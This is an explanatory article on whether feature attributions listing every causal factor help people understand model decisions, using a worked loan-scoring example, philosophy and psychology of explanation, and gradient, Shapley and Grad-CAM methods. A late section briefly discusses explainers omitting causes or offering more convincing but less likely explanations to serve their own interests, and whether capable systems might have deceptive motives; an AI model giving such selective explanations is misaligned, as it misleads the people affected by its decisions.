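# Whether attribution methods that list all causal factors help people understand model decisions

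## What attributions list and what counts as understanding a decision

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. It is part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or depend on their decisions. The scores may appear as a table, a bar chart or a heatmap laid over a picture or text, called a saliency map. According to Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the implicit promise of such displays is that people who see which parts of an input drive a model will understand how it decides. Whether a list of every factor fulfills that promise depends on what the list contains and what counts as understanding.

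A model is a function that turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. An input factor, or feature, is one item in the input, such as a column in a table of loan applications, a pixel or a word. A single decision is the output for one input, plus whatever rule turns that output into an action. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes knowing the reasons for one decision from knowing the patterns that hold across a model's behaviour. Feature attributions, as defined here, concern the single decision.

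### A loan score in eight numbers

A hypothetical lender uses a model to compute a score from eight facts about each applicant. The average applicant scores 65, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 60. One applicant scores 47, so the lender refuses the application. The contributions below measure how far each fact moved this applicant's score from the average.

| Factor | Contribution | Score if this factor alone were average |
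|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −14 | 61 |
| Debt ratio | −9 | 56 |
| Account age | −3 | 50 |
| Recent enquiries | −2 | 49 |
| Region | −1 | 48 |
| Income | +6 | 41 |
| Job length | +3 | 44 |
| Savings | +2 | 45 |

The negative contributions total −29 and the positive ones +11, which brings 65 down to 47. The model multiplies each factor's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a factor's contribution is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average value. If each missed payment lowers the score by 7 points, and this applicant has missed three where the average applicant has missed one, the contribution is −7 × (3 − 1) = −14. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, note that SHAP, a widely used attribution method, gives this formula for a linear model with statistically independent features.

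Such a model is additive, meaning that the effect of one factor never depends on the value of another, so eight numbers are enough. To find the score with any set of factors at their average values, a reader subtracts those factors' contributions from 47. The result is correct for all 256 possible sets. With an average debt ratio and account age, the applicant would have scored 59 and still missed approval. An average region as well would have raised the score to 60, enough for a loan.

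This makes the list a complete causal attribution, meaning that it names every factor that influenced the output. The phrase comes from *Human-friendly Explanations*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. The chapter builds on Tim Miller's work, which distinguishes attributing causes from explaining them to a person. Molnar expects readers to want the full list when they are debugging a model or when the law requires them to specify all influencing features.

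Even here, the list contains the −14 but not the 7 points per missed payment, so a reader who has seen only this applicant's numbers cannot score the next applicant.

### What makes a factor a cause

A factor is a cause of the output if changing it, with the other inputs held fixed, would have changed the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) formalizes this by defining a counterfactual output as what the model would have produced under a specified change, given what actually happened and with all other external factors fixed. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) takes the same idea from the philosopher James Woodward, for whom a causal explanation answers a question about what would have been different.

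This claim is only about a computer system. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the true facts about a person from the values entered into the algorithm, and treat only the entered values as causes of the output. Entering a different region in the lender's form would raise the score by a point, but that doesn't show that moving house makes anyone more likely to repay.

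Janzing and colleagues also point out that it makes no sense to ask how far an input is responsible for an output without specifying what the input should have been instead. This alternative input is called the baseline, and the scores change with it. If the baseline were another applicant who also had three missed payments, the refused applicant's missed payments would contribute zero, even though the model and the application had not changed.

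The same model can also yield different lists of causes depending on whether the score or the decision is being explained. An average debt ratio would have raised the score of 47 by nine points, so the debt ratio is a cause of the score. That change alone would not have reversed the refusal, so the debt ratio may not be listed as a cause of the decision.

### Why a deep network has no short, exact list

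Most modern models are not additive. Suppose the lender's model took off extra points only when an applicant had both a high debt ratio and missed payments. Those points would come from the combination, so any way of dividing them between the two factors would be a convention.

*Shapley Sets* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a model that computes X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, where the inputs are independent and each averages zero. When all three inputs equal 1, the output is 3, against an average of 0. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, gives each input a score of 1. Setting X₁ to zero does lower the output by 1, but setting X₂ to zero lowers it by 2, or by nothing if X₃ is already zero. The score of 1 for X₂ is the average of those two effects, so it is wrong as an estimate of either.

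Adding entries for combinations of inputs could repair the list. Bordt and von Luxburg show that any function can be written as a sum of terms for single inputs, pairs, triples and so on. Eight inputs produce up to 256 terms, including the constant, and a thousand inputs, about the number of pixels in a thumbnail image, can produce more than 10³⁰⁰. A list with one score per input has to combine these terms, which loses information. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether a model works through separate effects or complex interactions, and that an input can score zero while taking part in several interactions that cancel out.

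How much this matters depends on the model. In tests on four small tabular data sets, additive models without interactions predicted fairly well compared with more complicated ones, though some model with interactions usually did slightly better on the harder data sets. So for some loan-like problems, a lender could choose a model that has an exact list of attributions.

There is also evidence that large models rely on fewer interactions than the number possible. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced a language model's output on every masked version of an input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) likewise finds that a small set of interactions dominates under certain conditions, such as when interactions among very many inputs have a negligible effect. These findings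 support shorter lists, but the number of possible interactions grows exponentially, so even a small percentage can be a long list. Ten words have 1,024 possible combinations, of which 3% is about thirty. For twenty words, 3% is over thirty thousand. The shorter list also only approximates the model's output, so it lacks the exactness of the eight loan numbers.

### Three senses in which a list can be full

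Researchers call explanations "complete" for different reasons, and much confusion follows from running them together.

A list may name every input. The loan table does, and so would a bare ranking of the eight factors with no numbers attached.

The scores in a list may sum to the output, or more precisely to the difference between the output and the baseline's output. That is, Σφᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), where φᵢ is the score of factor i, x is the actual input and x′ is the baseline. For the loan, −18 = 47 − 65. Technical papers call this property "completeness", but "the sum-to-output property" is a better name because the list need not name every cause. A lender could report missed payments as −14, debt ratio as −9, income as +6 and "everything else" as −1, which sum to −18 but leave five factors unnamed. The individual scores can also be wrong even when the total is correct. For example, giving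 each of the eight factors a score of −2.25 would name every input and produce the correct total, but every score would be wrong.

A list may also cover the internal steps between input and output. In the lender's model these are eight multiplications and a sum, so listing them would add almost nothing to the table beyond the weights. In a deep network, a list of inputs leaves out the entire computation. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that a neural network can always be explained completely by revealing all its parameters and mathematical operations. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single picture.

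Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what drives the model, and comprehensibility is whether a person can understand the explanation. The ResNet printout is completely faithful, but the −2.25 list is far easier to understand even though it is false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* reasonably asks researchers to keep faithfulness separate from the other qualities they want in an explanation, since people can easily mistake a pleasing explanation for a true one. Gilpin and colleagues think it is hard to make an explanation both faithful and comprehensible. They also consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to raise trust when users cannot understand its limitations.

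An additive model with ten thousand inputs has an exact list of attributions, but nobody could hold that list in mind. This is one reason to doubt, as *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) does, the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

### How researchers measure understanding

Understanding is hard to observe directly. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose treating it as a set of abilities, which an experimenter can test. These are recognising what an output refers to, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening to get a chosen result, explaining, and designing such a system. Which ability matters depends on the person. A rejected applicant may want to judge whether the decision was fair, while a developer may need to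 repair the model.

The standard test of whether people can predict a model's output is forward simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it as giving people an explanation and an input and asking what the model will output, whether or not that output is right. For example, a participant might see a new loan application and predict whether the lender's model would approve it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) treats success on this test as a sign that the person understands why the model produces its outputs.

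That inference needs care. If participants also see the new applicant's eight contributions, they can add them to 65 to get the answer, so the test measures arithmetic. Baer and colleagues avoided this in an experiment with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes. Their heatmaps marked the decisive stretch of a curve but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley, which determined the class. People can also predict decisions from familiarity. Speith and colleagues imagine a job consultant who knows from experience which applicants a hiring system will favour, and note that such predictions need no causal knowledge of how the system works. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes a similar point about people who can replicate a process step by step without understanding it.

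Asking people to state the rule tests more directly whether they understand the reasons, but it penalises anyone who has learned a pattern and cannot put it into words. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 23 of the participants with fully correct heatmaps predicted at least 16 of 20 test cases correctly. Only 12 of them named the pattern that the AI used; nine named a wrong one and two named none. In a group whose heatmaps were slightly displaced, nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern predicted fewer than 16 cases correctly. Short free-text answers are hard to grade, so some of this mismatch may be noise.

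Spotting errors is a more practical test. A reader of the loan table might notice that region counts against the applicant and ask whether it stands in for ethnicity. Catching an error this way shows that the explanation exposed a particular fault to someone who knew what to look for, but it shows little about the rest of the model. Some errors are also so obvious that people catch them from the output alone.

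In another task, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call counterfactual simulation, people see an input and its output and must say what to change to get a different output. For the refused applicant, the change has to be worth 13 points. Bringing missed payments down to the average is enough, but fixing the debt ratio is not. This task tests causal knowledge more directly than prediction does, because people have to reason back from a result to the inputs that would produce it. But a correct answer may show only that someone understands one factor, and a change that would reverse the decision may be useless to the applicant, who cannot undo a missed payment.

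Many studies skip these tests and measure whether people decide better with an explanation than without one, for example whether loan officers approve more of the applicants who go on to repay. Better decisions are often what an organisation cares about, but they are an indirect measure of understanding. An officer who follows an accurate model will decide well even if they understand nothing about it, and understanding the model perfectly may not stop an officer from overruling it in the wrong cases.

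Finally, self-report means asking people how well they understand. It is easy to collect and records perceived understanding, which matters if the aim is satisfaction. But it is a poor guide to demonstrated understanding, which is what people can do with an explanation. Baer and colleagues gave two groups heatmaps that overlapped the decisive stretch by only 70% and 55%. Those groups predicted the AI's choices correctly 54% and 53% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%, yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

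## Philosophy and psychology on full and selected explanations

The loan table accounts for the full difference between the average score of 65 and the applicant's 47, but many philosophers and psychologists would deny that it explains the refusal. They think explaining means selecting, from a list of causes, the ones that answer someone's question. Experiments support some parts of this view and only arguments support the rest, which affects how much weight designers of attribution methods should give it.

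### From the total cause to the relevant one

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that the real cause of an event is the sum of all its conditions, and that there are no philosophical grounds for singling one out. For example, if someone eats a certain dish and dies, people call the dish the cause of death, although the same person in better health might have survived. A complete causal attribution is the closest thing in machine learning to what Mill meant by the real cause.

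Nobody could write down the total cause of an ordinary event. Korman and Khemlani, in *How people detect incomplete explanations*, cite the philosopher Carl Hempel, who thought the idea of a complete explanation is self-defeating because any event has infinitely many aspects to account for. Later philosophers accepted partial explanations. David Lewis held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. Peter Railton imagined an "ideal explanatory text" that would set out every cause and law behind an event, and he judged real explanations by how much of it they reveal. Neither account implies that a full list is a bad explanation, since the whole text would give more explanatory information than any part of it. The case against full lists needs a further premise about what people are asking for.

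Hempel's worry also applies less to a model than to an event in the world. The lender's model has eight inputs, and the table covers them all. The list becomes endless again only if the applicant asks why a missed payment subtracts 7 points, because that answer involves the training data and the people who collected it.

The further premise is that people who ask why something happened have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) credits Alan Garfinkel with first arguing for this, using a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he reportedly answered that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. The alternative the asker has in mind is called the foil, and a contrastive explanation cites what makes the difference between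 the outcome and the foil.

Germund Hesslow used the same idea to account for causal selection, the way people pick one cause out of many. Suppose a barn burns down. A lit cigarette, dry hay, oxygen and the lack of sprinklers all contributed, but most people would accept the cigarette alone as the explanation. In Hesslow's definition, as Miller sets it out, a cause explains why one object differs from a group of comparison objects if it passes two tests:

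1. If the comparison objects had also had the cause, they would have had the same outcome.
2. If the object in question had lacked the cause, it would not have had the outcome.

Oxygen fails the first test, because other barns are full of oxygen and do not burn. The cigarette passes both.

Under Peter Lipton's version, the difference condition, an explanation must cite a cause of the actual outcome that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with an imaginary classifier that sorts arthropods by five features: number of legs, number of eyes, number of wings, whether they have a stinger, and whether they have compound eyes. Flies and beetles differ only in the number of eyes, so an explanation of why the classifier called a picture a fly rather than a beetle only has to say that the animal has five eyes and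 a beetle has two. Without a foil, the explanation would have to cite all five features.

A foil does not shorten the explanation if it is merely that the event did not happen. Lipton argued that "Why P rather than not-P?" calls for all the causes of P. A specific foil shares much of its history with the actual event, so the explanation can omit the causes they share. But "not-P" covers every way the event could have failed to occur, so no causes can be omitted. Explaining why the barn burned down rather than not burning down would therefore require citing the oxygen too.

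Some philosophers dispute the contrastive account. Dennis Temple argued that "Why P rather than Q?" only means "Why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a conjunction. Lipton replied that answering the ordinary question would require a full explanation of P and another of why Q did not happen, which is more than the asker wants. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber accept that many questions are contrastive but deny that every question has a hidden foil. They note that people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about, and then the right answer is an unbroken chain of causes. That seems correct, and it allows for readers who want the full list of causes.

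### The contrast in the loan example

A reader can apply Hesslow's two tests to the loan table by comparing the refused applicant with the average applicant, who scores 65 and gets the loan. The first column of scores shows what the average applicant would score with the refused applicant's values for the named factors. The second shows what the refused applicant would score with average values for those factors.

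| Reason offered for the refusal | Average applicant with these values | Refused applicant without them |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 51, refused | 61, approved |
| Debt ratio | 56, refused | 56, refused |
| Debt ratio, account age, recent enquiries | 51, refused | 61, approved |
| Debt ratio, account age, region | 52, refused | 60, approved |

Missed payments alone pass both tests. The debt ratio alone would have led to the rejection of an otherwise average applicant, but correcting it would not have got this applicant approved. The debt ratio, account age and recent enquiries together pass both tests, with exactly the same scores as missed payments. This set still passes, though barely, if region replaces recent enquiries. Every other set that passes contains one of these three sets.

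The contrast shortens the list a great deal, but someone still has to choose among the answers that remain. "You missed three payments" and "your debt ratio was high, your account was new and you had made several recent enquiries" are both true and sufficient. An applicant might well find the second more useful, since paying down debts is still possible.

A different comparison changes which answers are correct. Suppose the applicant's neighbour has an average debt ratio, account age and number of recent enquiries, but otherwise has the same record, including three missed payments. The neighbour scores 61 and gets the loan. If the applicant asks why the lender treated the two of them differently, missed payments can't explain it because both missed three, so only the three-factor answer is correct.

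If someone asks why the score was 47 rather than the average 65, the answer is all eight rows, so in this sense the full table is already a contrastive explanation. *Human-friendly Explanations* says more generally that most interpretable models implicitly compare a case with an artificial or average one. However, the table explains only the score, and the applicant probably asked about the loan.

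Lipton's point about "not-P" also applies to loan applications. An application has only two outcomes, so "approved" means "not refused", and "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", read literally, calls for every cause. A particular comparison case, such as the neighbour or an average applicant, shortens the answer. Miller suggests that a system could use a normal case when the asker gives no foil. For example, a patient whom a program has diagnosed with glaucoma could see a comparison with typical people who do not have it. This is sensible, but it lets whoever builds the system decide what counts as normal.

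Some measures rank causes of the decision instead of causes of the score. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed one called responsibility. A factor's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes after which changing that factor would reverse the outcome. If factors can only be changed to their averages, changing missed payments alone reverses the refusal, so their responsibility is 1. Changing the debt ratio reverses it only after two other changes, such as to account age and region, so its responsibility is 1/3. Region also has a responsibility of 1/3, because changing it after the debt ratio and account age reverses the refusal too. This measure therefore ranks the debt ratio and region equally, although the table of contributions gives the debt ratio nine times the weight of region.

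Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility has some experimental support. Miller reports that Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had teams count triangles in pictures, with each team winning or losing on its combined accuracy, and then asked players how responsible each member was for the result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the ratings better than two simpler rules. A bar chart of contributions may therefore rank factors differently from how people would when assigning responsibility for the decision.

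### Miller's argument that attribution is not explanation

Miller's survey drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and brought these ideas into AI research. In a section called "Causal Attribution is Not Causal Explanation", he argues that extracting a chain of causes and showing it to someone does not necessarily explain anything. The person may still have to work out an explanation from the chain themselves. Miller thinks it is unreasonable to expect lay users to do this for most AI models, however the chain is presented.

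Miller divides explaining into a cognitive part, in which the explainer identifies the causes and selects a few, and a social part, in which the explainer conveys them to a particular person. Attribution methods stop after identifying the causes. Miller says this is often the easiest step, because the causes are accessible in the underlying model. That is true of the lender's weighted sum but much less true of a deep network, where interactions between inputs prevent any list of causes from being both short and exact.

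Part of this is about what "explain" means. A developer who finds a bug by reading a full attribution has understood something, whether the method or the developer did the explaining. The claim that people usually can't get from the list to understanding by themselves is the one with practical consequences, and only evidence can settle it.

Miller's strongest evidence concerns selection. Experiments show that people do select causes, and that they do so in patterned ways:

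- Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had people read about a Mr Jones, killed when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. In one version he had taken an unusual route home, and in another he had left work early. Asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only", people tended to undo whichever of these was unusual. When they took the side of the teenager's family instead, they more often undid something the teenager had done.
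- Vittorio Girotto and colleagues described a man who came home too late to save his wife, after three unavoidable delays and a drink at a bar. People overwhelmingly undid the drink, the one event he had controlled, wherever it came in the sequence.
- Ben Slugoski and colleagues asked people to explain why a boy had assaulted someone in a school fight. Participants changed their explanation according to what they thought the listener already knew, and mentioned the unusual factors that the listener was missing.
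- Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. Those who described mentioned more features, and those who explained concentrated on the features that separated one category from another.

The last experiment bears most directly on contrast. The two before it show that the best cause to mention depends on who could have acted differently and on what the listener knows. This makes selection harder to automate, because the model contains neither piece of information.

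Miller's claim about burden has weaker support. He writes that research indicates "the cognitive burden of complete explanations is too great". One illustration is the psychologist Denis Hilton's diagram of the causes in the story of Mr Jones. The story is a few paragraphs long, but the diagram has more than 20 events and 30 causes, of which people mention only a few. The diagram shows how quickly causes multiply, but not that seeing them all would make the crash harder to understand.

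Miller anticipates the objection that AI models have fewer causes to report than the real world. He replies that length is not the only issue, because people seem to be "cognitively wired" for contrastive explanations and so will find them more intuitive even when the full chain is short. He reasonably infers this from how people explain things to each other, but one result in his survey points the other way. In an experiment with song recommendations, Todd Kulesza and colleagues found that explanations that were both accurate and complete gave people the best mental models, though people judged them less worth the effort.

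Experimental evidence in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* challenges the contrastive account. People given a contrast still preferred to cite several factors that were jointly sufficient for the effect, not just the single factor that differed. In the barn example, they would name both the cigarette and the dry hay. Such an explanation may include more causes than Lipton's difference condition requires and still far fewer than all of them.

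### Whether people prefer fewer causes

The best-known evidence that people prefer short explanations comes from Lombrozo (2007), *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*. Participants diagnosed an alien with two symptoms, sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two others caused one each. The first experiment had 48 participants across two conditions. Of those given this choice, 96% found the single disease a more satisfying explanation than the pair.

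That might be good probabilistic reasoning, since catching two diseases is usually less likely than catching one. So in a second experiment Lombrozo told 144 people how common each disease was. In the most extreme condition, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 had one of the other two diseases and 620 had the other. The chance of having both was therefore (610/750) × (620/750), or about 67%, against 7% for the single disease. Over a third of participants in that condition still chose the single disease, even though the pair was ten times as likely, and 71% chose it across all conditions.

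Fewer people chose the single disease as it became less likely, so they were taking the probabilities into account. But Lombrozo estimated that they behaved as if the simpler explanation started with a fourfold advantage (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). If the pair of diseases was twice as likely, for instance, the group still favoured the single disease by about two to one. Arithmetic was not the obstacle, since 69% correctly solved a separate problem that required the same calculation. People no longer preferred the simpler explanation in a fourth experiment, where the probabilities unambiguously favoured the complex one. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* likewise found little or no effect of simplicity, and attributes this to having stated the joint probabilities outright.

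This work is weak support for showing users fewer factors, although writers on explainable AI often cite it for that purpose. Lombrozo's participants were choosing between rival accounts of what had happened. If Treda has the single disease, there is no need to suppose the other two. In an attribution table, all eight facts did move the score, so they are not rival explanations. People who prefer to believe in fewer causes may not prefer to hear about fewer of the known ones.

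How strongly people prefer simple explanations also depends on the causal structure of the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the strongest preference in cases like Treda's, where either one cause or two could explain two separate effects. The preference was only modest when people chose between one cause and two that jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third structure. A loan refusal is a single effect with several joint causes, so it seems closer to the case where the preference was modest.

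People often prefer more complex explanations of real events. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues (2017) asked questions such as why China's population was not falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural people were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) reports that participants preferred an answer combining these reasons to either alone. Zemla's team also collected explanations from sites such as Reddit and found that people rated the more complex ones as better.

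Lim and Oppenheimer tried to reconcile the two sets of findings by proposing that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event. They wrote short scenarios, such as a university having a great year, with either one supporting detail or three. In their first study, 286 people rated how complex a satisfying explanation would have to be on a scale from 1 to 9, averaging 5.59 for the detailed scenarios and 4.95 for the simple ones. A later study with 253 people kept the number of details constant but varied whether they agreed or conflicted. People again said a satisfying explanation would have to be slightly more complex when the details conflicted (5.67 against 5.15). In another study, 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written. They preferred the more complex explanations for both simple and detailed scenarios, but the effect was about twice as strong for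 the detailed ones.

These differences are small, and "complex" did not mean a longer list of causes. When 201 people wrote their own explanations, they gave about the same number of causes for the detailed scenarios (1.29 on average) as for the simple ones (1.26), but they used more words (about 31 versus 26). People mostly said more about the same one or two causes when the event was more complicated.

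Korman and Khemlani's experiments suggest that deep explanations, which trace a chain of causes, may feel more complete than broad ones, which list separate causes. Participants imagined being teachers and graded students' explanations from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). The explanations concerned invented things, such as a factory device called a Zindo. Some described a chain, in which releasing a valve makes the Zindo engage a pump, and engaging the pump makes it narrow an aperture. Others gave two separate causes of the same effect. In the first experiment, with 51 people, chains of two links averaged 3.56 and pairs of separate causes averaged 3.02. In the second, with 50 people, the averages were 3.26 and 2.83. Korman and Khemlani propose that people can hold a chain in mind as one possibility but have to keep track of two when the causes are separate.

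Feature attributions have the less satisfying structure. They link missed payments, debt ratio and other inputs to the score separately, without connecting the inputs to each other or showing how any of them has its effect. A list that names every input can therefore still strike readers as incomplete. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from two small experiments that used unfamiliar devices and never presented more than two causal statements at a time.

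All of these studies measured what people find satisfying, likely or complete, and none tested whether people could use the explanation afterwards. How people rate an explanation can differ from what they can do with it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood devices such as zippers and helicopters, and the ratings dropped once people had to explain step by step how the devices worked. Greta Warren and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap for contrastive explanations, using a system that predicted whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. People were more satisfied with explanations of the form "he would have been under the limit if he had drunk less" than with plain causal ones, but they predicted the system's decisions equally well with either. So studies of which explanations people prefer can't show whether people understand more from a short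 list or a long one.

### When a complete list is a fair demand

Molnar accepts most of Miller's case and advises giving one to three reasons, even if the world is more complex. But he limits this advice to explanations for lay people and people with little time, and does not apply it to debugging or to cases where the law requires listing every feature.

This exception is needed because the rules for selecting a good everyday explanation depend on the explainer already knowing which causes matter. A developer looking for a fault does not know this, and the faulty factor may be one that any sensible selection rule would drop. An auditor who needs to confirm that a model ignores some factor is in the same position, because the factor's absence from a list of three reasons does not show that the model ignores it.

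Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that completeness is not a fair demand in general. He is concerned with people who want to know whether a decision about them was justified. We do not ask human officials for complete explanations, he points out. If a council bans tall buildings, people want the two or three considerations that weighed with the majority, not scans of the councillors' brains. A machine that does an official's job should, in his view, meet the same standard by default. He thinks an explanation is often good enough if it is brief and lets people predict what the system will do in other cases.

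The argument is a good reason not to reject every simplified explanation of a neural network, but Zerilli allows exceptions. He thinks people need deeper explanations to repair or improve a system, and when a system relies on a correlation that nobody can interpret. For example, one model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Nobody could have judged the model's advice without knowing about that treatment. He also suggests that we may expect fuller explanations from simpler systems. By that standard, the applicant can fairly ask for all eight rows, because the lender can produce them with almost no effort.

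Zerilli argues that a machine's reasons need be no less reliable than a human official's, partly because the systems he considers are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. This is plausible for a model that scores parole applicants, but it would need a separate defence for more capable systems. He also acknowledges that, even in simple models, many features may contribute about equally. A short list of them will then not support reliable predictions, and a list long enough to support them may be too long to understand. A short explanation works for the refused applicant because one factor is worth 14 points, but it could not have been both true and sufficient if 14 factors had been worth one point each.

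### What the chooser can leave out

Someone who selects which causes to explain may omit the one that matters most to the person asking. Region lowers the applicant's score by only one point, but one of the three sufficient answers depends on it. A lender who answers "missed payments" has told the truth, passed Hesslow's tests and followed Molnar's advice, but the applicant won't learn from that answer that the model uses region. If region stands in for ethnicity, it may be the factor the applicant most needs to know about, however small its contribution.

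Zerilli's two conditions do not remove this danger. He imagines a risk-scoring tool that raises a defendant's score for being Hispanic, and says that knowing this would be enough to challenge the score in court. That is right, but only if the explanation mentions the defendant's heritage. He also cites a real tool whose scores could be predicted from just a person's age and number of previous convictions, although he says it used 137 variables. An explanation that named only those two would be brief and would predict the scores well, but the defendant could not tell from it whether any of the other 135 had counted against them.

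Explainers may also leave out causes to serve their own interests. Miller notes that the explainer and the person asking can have different goals. A company may want its customer's trust, while the customer wants to understand, and Miller says a less likely but more convincing explanation could then serve the company better. Psychologists have documented habits that would make such an explanation easy to accept. In Lombrozo's third experiment, people watched a series of aliens test positive or negative for each disease, chose an explanation for Treda's symptoms, and then estimated how common the diseases were. Those who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common its cause was. A short explanation can thus distort people's memory of the evidence against it.

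Letting the applicant choose the comparison, as in the question about the neighbour, would take some of this power away from the lender. But people can only ask about contrasts that occur to them, and an applicant who has no idea that region matters will not ask about it. A stronger safeguard is to give the affected person a short explanation and back it with a fuller, more faithful one that someone can check. Zerilli describes this as the generally accepted ideal, though he thinks it is often unnecessary. The lender would give the applicant one reason and keep the eight rows available. For a deep network, this safeguard depends on whether anyone can produce a full and accurate list of factors.

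## How gradient, saliency and Shapley methods score factors

Several methods score every input of a deep network. Their scores for the same output can differ widely, often because the methods measure different things.

Two functions show how much the methods' scores can differ. Each has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 0 when both are 0 and 1 when both are 1. The product, f = x₁ × x₂², is 0 unless both inputs are nonzero. The capped sum, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), reaches 1 when either input is 1, even if the other is 0. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ when both equal 1. The baseline is zero, so removing an input means setting it to zero.

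| Method | Product | Capped sum | Question behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | How fast would the output change if this input moved slightly? |
| Removing one input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | How far would the output fall without this input? |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | How much did this input add while all inputs rose together from the baseline? |
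| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | How much does this input add on average when inputs arrive one at a time? |

Every number in the table is a correct answer to its own question.

### Scores from the gradient

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input. For the product, the slopes at (1, 1) are x₂² = 1 and 2x₁x₂ = 2, so a small change in x₂ moves the output twice as far as the same change in x₁. For the capped sum, the inputs total 2, well past the cap, so a small change in either input does not change the output and both slopes are 0.

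Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to draw saliency maps for an image classifier. They started from a linear model, whose weights show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for all the pixels in a single pass. The method requires access to the model's internals and an output that varies smoothly enough to have a gradient.

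A gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. In the lender's model, the gradient for missed payments is −7 for every applicant, including those who have never missed one. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives applicants with no missed payments a score of zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient times input as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be poor for others. For the product, gradient times input gives scores of 1 and 2, which total 3, although the output rose by only 1. For the capped sum, it still gives zero.

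Researchers call this problem with the capped sum "saturation", and it also occurs in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of an image classifier as a baseline image gradually turns into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so even pixels that the network depends on heavily can have small gradients at the complete photograph.

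Gradient maps also look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ gradient(x + noise)

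*SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of an image. It found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. These settings were chosen by eye because nobody knew what the correct map was. The paper also acknowledges that the scattered pixels in unsmoothed maps might really be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would hide something true. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, which adds more noise to almost every map.

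Smoothing does not fix saturation either. With noise of 0.2, the average gradients are 1.04 and 2 for the product and almost exactly zero for the capped sum.

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. It works on convolutional networks, a type of image model that builds up grids called feature maps, each showing where some visual pattern appears. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the feature maps from the last convolutional layer:

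1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients within each map k to get its weight, αₖ.
3. Multiply each map Aₖ by its weight, add up the results, and replace negative totals with zero. The heatmap is therefore max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).

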